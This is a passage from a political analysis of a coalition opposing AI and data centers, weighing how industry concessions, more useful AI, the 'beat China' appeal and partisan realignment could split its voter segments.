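Companies could offer concessions. Mickle reports that Trump proclaimed early in 2026 that tech companies must pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. Voters rejected data centers that November anyway. They may not have believed the promise, or they may have cared more about water, land and noise. Companies have also adopted some of their critics' language. Weigel describes advertisements from the industry committee's nonprofit arm that called for AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win.

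An offer like that would probably appeal first to Hopeful Regulators, who already find the industry's message convincing. Walt would want to know who enforced the standards, and Ruth would be unmoved. Owen would have the most to lose, because a law on children and copyright could satisfy many of his allies without affecting the systems he fears. This is the best argument for the alliance to agree on its minimum demands before the companies make an offer.

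If AI became more useful, Denise would leave the coalition, and so would anyone who opposed data centers mainly because they seemed to waste electricity. Support for regulation as a whole might hardly change, because Hopeful Regulators use and like AI but still want strong laws. Tech-Positive Urbanites could even become more worried, because an AI that works better is more likely to take their jobs. Support for a pause would fall more than support for testing, since a pause would make people give up something they valued.

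The argument that America must beat China could also divide the alliance. *California AI Compass* asked some people how important it was for America to advance AI and others how important it was to do so "before China does". Mentioning China raised net importance from −39 to +2 among Alarmed Populists but lowered it from +77 to +44 among Market Optimists. Alarmed Populists are the segment most likely to support a pause, and the appeal to beat China moved them most. Bannon's proposal to cut China off might keep some of them in the alliance, whereas Sanders's treaty could lose them.

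If AI became a partisan issue, Republicans would be the most likely to leave the coalition, and there are already signs that it is becoming one. Trapnell reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio for the Democrats after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, saying that tech executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Republican voters who hear mainly Democrats criticize AI may start to defend it, as happened with other technologies that became party symbols.

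The Anti-Green Right would be the tribe to watch, because its party loyalty conflicts with its opinion of AI. It voted for Trump by 56 points but has a net view of AI companies of −33. Echelon found that it makes up nearly half of the Trump voters who are most likely to turn out. Losing it would make a national testing law much harder to pass, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and neither party usually has that many. Local data center bans would be less vulnerable, because they need only a majority in one town and Republicans can vote for one without agreeing with Democrats about anything else.
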